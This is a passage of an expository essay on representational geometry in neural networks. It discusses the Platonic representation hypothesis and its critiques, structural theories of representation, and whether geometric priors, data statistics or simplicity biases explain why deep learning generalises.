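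In the model of text by Korchinski and colleagues, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes. If there are ten equally strong attributes and "hot" and "cold" differ only in temperature, they agree on nine attributes and disagree on one, so their vectors have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Two words for high temperature that differ in three other attributes, such as formality, have a cosine of only (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, so the opposites are closer together. The sign of one coordinate still distinguishes "hot" from "cold", but the overall distance between their vectors doesn't reflect that they are opposites.

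Human judgements don't fully settle what closeness in a representation means. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that people tend to mistake patterns of word use for meaning, and that tests of "semantic similarity" depend on vague human ratings. One rater might call "hot" and "cold" similar because both describe temperature, while another might call them dissimilar because they are opposites.

In longer texts, the geometry can reflect the layout of the prompt. Zhou, who found that offsets between listed facts followed the order of the facts, also studied the activations at the end of a question about the list. On lists with new names, the position of the relevant fact explained 66 per cent of the question-dependent variation in these activations in Qwen, 29 per cent in Gemma and 49 per cent in Llama. The person named in the question explained none of it. Questions about two unrelated people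 can therefore have similar activations because each person's fact came second in its list.

Zhou then replaced all the activations at that point with those from a question about a different list. The model usually answered with the fact from its own list that was in the position the other question had asked about. This happened in 80.9 per cent of cases for Qwen, 72.0 per cent for Gemma and 51.3 per cent for Llama. These models clearly use the pattern, but it encodes a fact's position in the list rather than what the fact is about.

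### Do different networks agree because they share a world?

If networks with different designs and data arrive at the same geometry, it is probably not an accident of one training run. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further and propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They treat photographs and sentences as projections of the same underlying events. They argue that as networks learn more tasks, fewer representations can serve them all, so capable networks should become more alike.

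They measured agreement between models by comparing nearest neighbours. For a set of captioned photographs, they found each photograph's k nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's k nearest neighbours in a language model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. If k = 10 and four neighbours match, that pair scores 0.4. Better language models agreed more with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another.

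Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of agreement rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. For unrelated random representations, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole tables of inner products, gives a score that grows with the ratio of dimensions to items. The nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, regardless of the number of dimensions. For ten neighbours among 1024 items, that is about 0.01. Deeper models also have more chances of a high score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

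To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched their pictures, then recomputed the best match between layers. Repeating this many times gave a range of chance scores. They then rescaled the real score so that the 95th percentile of that range became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1. If the 95th percentile is 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.3 becomes (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.125.

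Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that performance and agreement are linked only under the nearest-neighbour measure.

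You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores distances, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the items (the minimum spanning tree). Agreement on these links also rose with model size, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score.

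The high correlation is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local, and the correlation may partly reflect these local links.

You and colleagues' result about distances is more convincing. They gave each shared link a weight

w = exp( −|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

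| Strictness | Local agreement retained | Global agreement retained |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test must lower any score, but the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened. The same pattern appeared for models of video and text.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the Platonic hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", and Yao and colleagues argue that whether it is true depends on which transforms are allowed. If we allow any invertible linear map, two representations with at least as many dimensions as items can usually be matched perfectly, so a match is not evidence of convergence. Some of the models that Gröger and colleagues tested had up to eight times as many dimensions as items. If we allow only isometries, the hypothesis is almost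 certainly false. Nearest-neighbour agreement corresponds to an intermediate choice, similarity transformations, which allow uniform scaling as well as isometries.

Approximate agreement between networks can still be useful. In his thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) describes each item by its angles to a shared set of reference items. These descriptions are similar enough across independently trained networks to connect part of one network to part of another without further training.

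It is harder to show that the agreement comes from reality itself. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that every sensor maps events one-to-one onto observations, which would make co-occurrence statistics identical in pictures and text. But real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues themselves note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, which may limit convergence.

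A more modest explanation is that the models' training data share structure, because people photograph and write about many of the same things and choose captions to fit pictures. If so, agreement between a vision model and a language model is good evidence of structure common to their data, but evidence about the world only as far as the data reflect it. Similar architectures may also contribute, since all the vision models in You and colleagues' main test were transformers. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which tests networks that learn to predict an environment, supports convergence but also finds limits that depend on the architecture.

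Agreement between networks does not show that they share our concepts either. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that two models could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept.

### Is shared structure enough for representation?

A street map represents a city partly because its lines are arranged like the city's streets. Structural accounts of representation generalise this idea, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers whether it applies to language models.

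The classic difficulty comes from the mathematician Max Newman, who in 1928 objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the world. Newman argued that any large enough collection has any structure we like if we are free to choose the relation. For example, we can assign each of twelve pebbles to a different month and call two pebbles "adjacent" when their months are adjacent. The pebbles then form a ring in calendar order, but we have learned only that there are twelve of them.

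Linear probes can also produce misleading patterns. If twelve random activation vectors, one for each month, are linearly independent, some linear map places them exactly on a circle in calendar order. Finding such a map is therefore not evidence that the network represents months in a circle unless the map also works on items not used to fit it.

*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies that Newman's objection applies only to the claim that *some* relation exists. The paper traces an answer to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that structure can ground content if the system uses the relations. The pebble calendar does not use the distances between pebbles. Attention uses the scores between queries and keys but need not use the angles between keys, so this requirement agrees with Yao and colleagues' rule about rewriting the weights.

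Intervention experiments test whether the network uses a geometric relation in its computation. Mistral's circle of weekdays passes this test, but the arc between Monday and Tuesday fails it as a representation of the time of day.

A network's use of a structure still doesn't determine what the structure is about. When Llama adds 6 and 8, the relation among the numbers is the same in plain arithmetic and in "six months after August", so it cannot determine whether 14 stands for a number or a month. That depends on the question and on what later layers do with the result. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Platonic hypothesis, that without a criterion for what a representation is about, agreement between models could reflect spurious correlations. The paper therefore calls for an analysis based on tasks.

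Culcu tried to identify which philosophical view of structure machine-learning researchers hold by classifying five papers. The criteria were whether a paper treats neurons and features as things in their own right, whether it describes structure as discovered or imposed, and whether any discovered structure is empirical or mathematical. Three papers fitted structural idealism, the view that people impose structures to organise experience and make predictions. One fitted eliminative structuralism, the view that only structures exist, and one fitted non-eliminative structuralism, the view that objects exist but their place in a structure defines them. None fitted structural realism, the view that structures exist in nature and science discovers them.

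Culcu concludes from five papers that the field has "overwhelmingly" chosen to treat networks as tools that construct useful representations, but five papers are too few to support that conclusion. One person did all the coding, and chose the papers partly because they could be understood without specialist knowledge. The papers deal mainly with interpretability, explanation and reasoning. The sample does not include Huh and colleagues' paper, whose claim that networks converge on a model of reality is much closer to realism.

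## Do geometric priors explain why deep learning works?

People who credit geometric priors with the success of deep learning may be making any of three claims:

- **Classification:** each major architecture has a domain and a symmetry group.
- **Design:** engineers can turn a known symmetry into a network layer.
- **Causal explanation:** networks succeed because their architectures have these symmetries, and would do worse without them.

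Bronstein and colleagues say their project has two purposes, classification and design. Culcu attributes to them the causal claim that geometric priors explain why deep learning works, but leaves out the textbook's hedge.

The classification is sound mathematics, but it would be just as sound if all these networks performed badly.

Engineers can test the design method by building a network and measuring its error. *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (Kieval, 2026) gives another reason to use the method in science. Scientists can seldom interpret the weights of a generic network, so accurate predictions give them little reason to think that its internal structure matches anything in the system they study. Kieval argues that a constraint taken from established theory adds background knowledge about that system, which gives scientists some justification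 for thinking that the network has learned real structure, though later evidence could overturn it. This argument depends on the theory being right but doesn't require the constraint to improve accuracy.

Even if photographs and successful image networks both have shift symmetry, the symmetry may not be why the networks succeed. They might have learned it without having it built in, as vision transformers largely do, or they might succeed because of something else they share, such as depth or the way they train. To show that building in the symmetry causes the success, researchers have to change that part of the design while holding everything else fixed.

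### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues kept the architecture fixed but gave each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten classes. Convolutional networks still learned the labels perfectly, but they classified only about 10 per cent of new pictures correctly, which is chance. With the true labels, the same kind of network classified more than 85 per cent of new pictures correctly.

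Shift invariance does almost nothing to prevent a network from fitting random labels. If no two training pictures are shifted copies of each other, all 10^50,000 possible labellings are compatible with exact invariance. Since the architecture was the same for the true and random labels, it can't explain on its own why the network generalised only from the true ones. An explanation also has to cover the data and why training picks a good function from the many that fit.

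The paper also contains some evidence in favour of geometric priors. Fully connected and convolutional networks both learned the true training labels almost perfectly, but the fully connected ones classified only a little over half of the new pictures correctly. A convolutional network trained without data augmentation or a penalty on its weights classified about 86 per cent correctly. Something in the architecture clearly matters, though we can't credit the whole gap to convolution because the networks also differed in depth and size.

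### Predicting individual pictures

Image generators allow a stricter test, because a theory based on locality and shift equivariance predicts the individual pictures they produce. A diffusion model learns to estimate a clean picture x₀ from a noisy version, x = √α·x₀ + √(1−α)·η, where η is random noise and α falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps.

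The estimate with the lowest average squared error on the training set is a weighted average of the training pictures x_i:

estimate(x) = Σ w_i·x_i, with w_i proportional to exp( −‖x − √α·x_i‖² / (2(1−α)) ).

Suppose there are two training pictures, and the squared distances in this formula are 4 and 6. When the noise variance 1 − α is 0.5, the nearer picture has 88 per cent of the weight. When the variance is 0.05, the other picture's weight falls to about two billionths. As the noise disappears, the estimate becomes the nearer training picture. A network that fully achieved its training objective could therefore only reproduce pictures it had trained on. Real diffusion models produce new pictures, so they must fall short of the objective in some way that is useful.

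A diffusion model that learned the ideal score function for its training set would only reproduce training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, propose that locality and shift equivariance prevent the network from learning this function. They derive the best possible estimate of it under each constraint.

- With equivariance alone, the average runs over all shifted copies of the training pictures, so the model can produce only shifted training pictures.
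- With locality alone, the estimate for each pixel depends only on a patch around it, which the formula compares with patches at the same place in the training pictures. Distant parts of the new picture can then come from different training pictures.
- With both constraints, the formula compares each patch with training patches from any place.

The result is a mosaic in which each pixel has the same value as the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. For example, suppose the training set is one black picture and one white one, and patches are 3 by 3 pixels. The model can then produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. This includes stripes two pixels wide, where six of the nine pixels in each patch match the central one, but not stripes one pixel wide, where only three match.

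Kamb and Ganguli compared the pictures these formulas produced with those from trained networks given the same starting noise. The table shows the median r² over 100 pictures, where 1 means perfect agreement. ResNets and U-Nets are both convolutional, and the U-Nets work at several scales.

| Network and training pictures | Locality and equivariance | Locality alone | Memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
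| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, faces | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| U-Net, faces | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| ResNet with edges that wrap round, MNIST digits | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

The formulas agree remarkably well with the networks even though they involve no training. They even reproduce the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. These mistakes arise because the patches are less than about five pixels wide late in the process, so distant parts of a garment become legs or sleeves independently.

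Most of the improvement over memorising comes from locality. In the first three rows, adding equivariance raises r² by only 0.03 to 0.06. For the U-Net trained on faces, it lowers r², probably because eyes and mouths are always in about the same place and the network uses this. Equivariance matters most in the last row, where there is no image border to indicate a pixel's position.

Kamb and Ganguli fit the patch size to the trained network at each step rather than deriving it. The fitted size shrinks to 3 by 3 pixels by the end. A U-Net's output at one pixel can depend on the whole picture, so its architecture doesn't force it to use such small patches.

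### Where does the locality come from?

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trace the locality of diffusion models to the training images. They measured how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer showed similar sensitivity patterns, although the transformer's attention connects every part of the image to every other. Both patterns resembled that of the Wiener filter, the best linear method for removing noise, which we can calculate from how pixels vary together across the dataset.

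The Wiener filter splits a picture into uncorrelated patterns and multiplies each one by v/(v + σ²), where v is the pattern's variance in the data and σ² is the variance of the noise. For two neighbouring pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the shared brightness has v = 1.9 and the difference has v = 0.1. If σ² = 1, the factors are 0.66 and 0.09, so the estimate for one pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. If σ² = 0.01, these weights become 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at any noise level. A filter calculated from photographs is local because nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, and it becomes more local as the noise falls.

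Two further results support this explanation. In a dataset of centred faces, distant pixels can be correlated, and a trained network's sensitivity near one eye followed such correlations to the other eye. Lukoianov and colleagues also added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every picture in CIFAR-10. A new U-Net trained on these pictures became sensitive to a W-shaped set of pixels once the noise was weak enough for the letter to matter. The architecture was the same, so the change in the data caused the change in behaviour.

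They then replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions calculated from the Wiener filter. The new formula predicted a trained network's pictures with an average r² of 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on faces. Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored 0.30 and 0.80, and the plain Wiener filter scored 0.41 and 0.82. Adding shift equivariance to the new formula did not improve it. A second copy of the network, trained from a different random start, scored 0.85 and 0.98, so even the best formula misses much of what the networks do, especially on CIFAR-10. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because the two groups tested different networks and summarised the results differently.

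Kamb and Ganguli's result still shows that locality and equivariance are enough to predict much of what small convolutional models produce, wherever the locality comes from. But we can no longer treat their agreement scores as evidence that convolution causes the locality. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) still builds on their mechanism.

The statistics of the pictures don't fully explain it either, because the memorising formula uses the same training pictures as the Wiener filter and has a lower training error. Some property of the networks or the training must lead to something like the filter instead of memorisation. That property is probably not convolution, because the transformer behaves similarly. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also notes that diffusion models of different designs tend to produce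 similar pictures when trained on the same data. In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that architecture affects picture quality but mainly serves to capture the locality already in the data. They tested fairly simple networks, and their formula uses only correlations between pairs of pixels and assumes the same sensitivity for every input.

### A preference for simple functions

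One candidate for the missing property is a general preference for simplicity, which Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and colleagues defend in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). The no-free-lunch theorems prove that all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible labelling of the data, and people often conclude that each kind of problem needs its own specialised method. Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems, unlike random labellings, have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short computer program can generate them, and that many kinds of neural network favour such problems.

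Their evidence includes convolutional networks that learned from tabular data with no spatial structure, where image geometry could not have helped. They also found that language models give higher probability to simpler sequences, even with random weights.

A standard theorem links short descriptions to generalisation. If K bits are enough to describe a trained network and it has n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

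error on new data ≤ training error + √( (K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With 50,000 examples and a network that compresses to 5000 bits, the square root is about 0.19, so the error on new data is at most 19 percentage points above the training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes can't be compressed this far, because the labels alone take about 166,000 bits. The square root is then 1.07, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The same network can therefore generalise well from real labels and fail on random ones, as Zhang and colleagues observed.

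In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that this behaviour isn't unique to neural networks. A polynomial of very high degree can do the same if the fitting method penalises higher powers more heavily. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit noise. Wilson recommends soft biases of this kind, which allow many functions but favour simple ones, over hard restrictions such as exact symmetry. He still considers some aspects of deep learning relatively distinctive, including its ability to learn representations.

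Geometry could still play a role under this view, because symmetric functions are often simpler to describe. On the ring of four pixels, a shift-equivariant linear map has four weights, compared with 16 for a general one. A learner biased toward short descriptions might therefore favour symmetric functions even if no one builds the symmetry in. The disagreement is about whether designers need to build it in.

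A preference for simplicity doesn't explain all the evidence either. Parity has a very short program, yet gradient-based training can't learn it efficiently, so networks must prefer some kind of simplicity other than short program length. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, which makes a preference for short programs hard to test. A general preference for simplicity also doesn't explain why convolutional networks did so much better than fully connected ones on the same photographs. We need to know which simple functions each architecture favours, and locality and weight sharing plausibly explain the difference.

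### Simple physical laws

Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, later joined by David Rolnick, look to physics for the simplicity that could explain why deep learning works. In a short commentary on their paper, also titled *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Downes (2016) summarises their idea that the laws of physics favour certain outcomes and that neural networks have a similar bias.

In most physical theories, the energy of a system is a polynomial of low degree, usually between two and four. Networks can compute such functions cheaply. If σ is a smooth nonlinear function and x and y are small, four hidden units are enough to multiply them, because

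σ(x+y) + σ(−x−y) − σ(x−y) − σ(y−x) ≈ 4σ″(0)·xy.

Locality and shift symmetry both reduce the number of coefficients needed to specify an energy function. For a picture with 1000 pixels, a general energy function made of products of two pixel values has 500,500 coefficients. If each pixel interacts only with itself and its four nearest neighbours, and the edges wrap round, 3000 remain. If the energy also has shift symmetry, only three remain: one for a pixel with itself, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical neighbours.

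Locality and symmetry produce the entire reduction from 500,500 to three, so this explanation overlaps heavily with the geometric one. It mainly adds the low degree, which keeps the starting number from growing exponentially with the number of pixels.

The link from physical energy to a label such as "cat" is indirect. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue that a long chain of simple steps produces the data, and that a deep network can undo these steps one at a time. Their argument resembles the ones based on the hierarchical grammars and compositional sparsity. Like the compositional sparsity argument, it leaves open whether training will find a suitable network.

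### The case of language

Language is the hardest case for the claim that geometric priors explain why deep learning works, because designers deliberately break the permutation symmetry that the classification assigns to transformers. Standard attention also has no built-in locality or separation of scales.

Transformers still have some geometric structure, such as the shift symmetry that rotary encodings restore. They also apply the same weights at every position, which probably means they need much less training data.

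But weight sharing can't explain why transformers replaced recurrent networks, which also use the same weights at every step. Recurrent networks are more geometrically constrained because they pass information along the text one token at a time, while transformers link distant tokens directly. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that recurrent networks called LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as transformers, but did worse on later ones.

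The circles and maps inside language models don't support the claim that geometric priors explain why deep learning works. The best account of these shapes derives them from symmetries in the statistics of text, and nobody built those symmetries into the architecture.

### Can mathematical structure explain without naming causes?

A geometric explanation cites a mathematical property, such as a symmetry, and does not trace what each part of the network does. Philosophers have studied similar explanations in other sciences. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, adopts four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić for explanations based on topology, which studies the properties of a shape or network that survive stretching and bending:

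1. The system has the mathematical property.
2. The thing to be explained is an empirical fact.
3. If the property had been different, the fact would have been different too.
4. The property answers the question of why the fact holds.

Rabiza uses an example from Chris Olah to illustrate non-causal explanation. Points of class A lie between −1/3 and 1/3 on a line, and points of class B lie on both sides, between −1 and −2/3 and between 2/3 and 1. A network with one unit in each layer can't separate the classes, however many layers it has. With the usual activation functions, each layer preserves or reverses the order of the points, so class A always stays between the two halves of class B, and no single cut-off can divide the classes. This mathematical impossibility explains the failure without describing any causal process. With two units in a layer, the network can succeed. Rabiza's generalisation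 that n-dimensional data need n + 1 hidden units is too broad. It suits cases in which one class surrounds the other, but a single unit can separate two classes that lie on opposite sides of a straight line.

The geometric theory explains some limitations of neural networks well. For example, a linear, shift-invariant network can't tell a cat from the same pixels in random order, and a diffusion model with equivariance but no locality can at best produce shifted copies of its training images. Success is harder to explain this way, because a constraint can rule out bad functions without guaranteeing that training finds a good one.

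Meeting the third condition for an explanation of success usually requires an experiment. Rabiza criticises a study of newsgroup posts on this point. The study found more classification errors where clusters of posts overlapped, but the researchers did not change the clusters to see whether the errors changed. A table of successful architectures and their symmetry groups has the same weakness. Cohen and Welling's comparison of ordinary and group-equivariant networks comes closer to meeting the condition because they changed the symmetry and measured the error. However, the number of feature maps also changed.

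"Why does deep learning work?" could mean why a convolutional network classifies new photographs better than a fully connected one, or why a network generalises from true labels and not from random ones. Under the fourth condition, locality and weight sharing could explain the first, because the two networks differ in these respects, but not the second, because the architecture is the same in both cases.

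Cameron Buckner offers a causal explanation in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018). He argues that deep convolutional networks perform "transformational abstraction", gradually converting pictures into forms that depend less on irrelevant variation such as pose and position. He attributes this to specific parts of the network. Filters detect features, rectifying units such as ReLU pass on only sufficiently strong responses, and pooling treats a feature in slightly different places as the same. Researchers can test this account by removing or replacing one of the parts.

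Vision transformers develop a similar tolerance without the alternating layers of filters and pooling that Buckner describes. An explanation in terms of invariance can cover both designs because it leaves out their parts. But it doesn't explain how either network becomes invariant, so it complements an explanation in terms of those parts.

Grimsley is more pessimistic in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that causal explanations of deep networks fail because the networks are too complex for anyone to state the relevant causal relationships between their parts, and that many non-causal explanations fail too. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* suggests that the difficulty arises partly because philosophers mostly apply accounts of explanation developed for concrete phenomena, although the models are mathematical objects. But a causal explanation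 need not describe how a network's parts interact. Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint W to the training pictures and showed, without interpreting any weights, that correlations between pixels determine which pixels a network uses.
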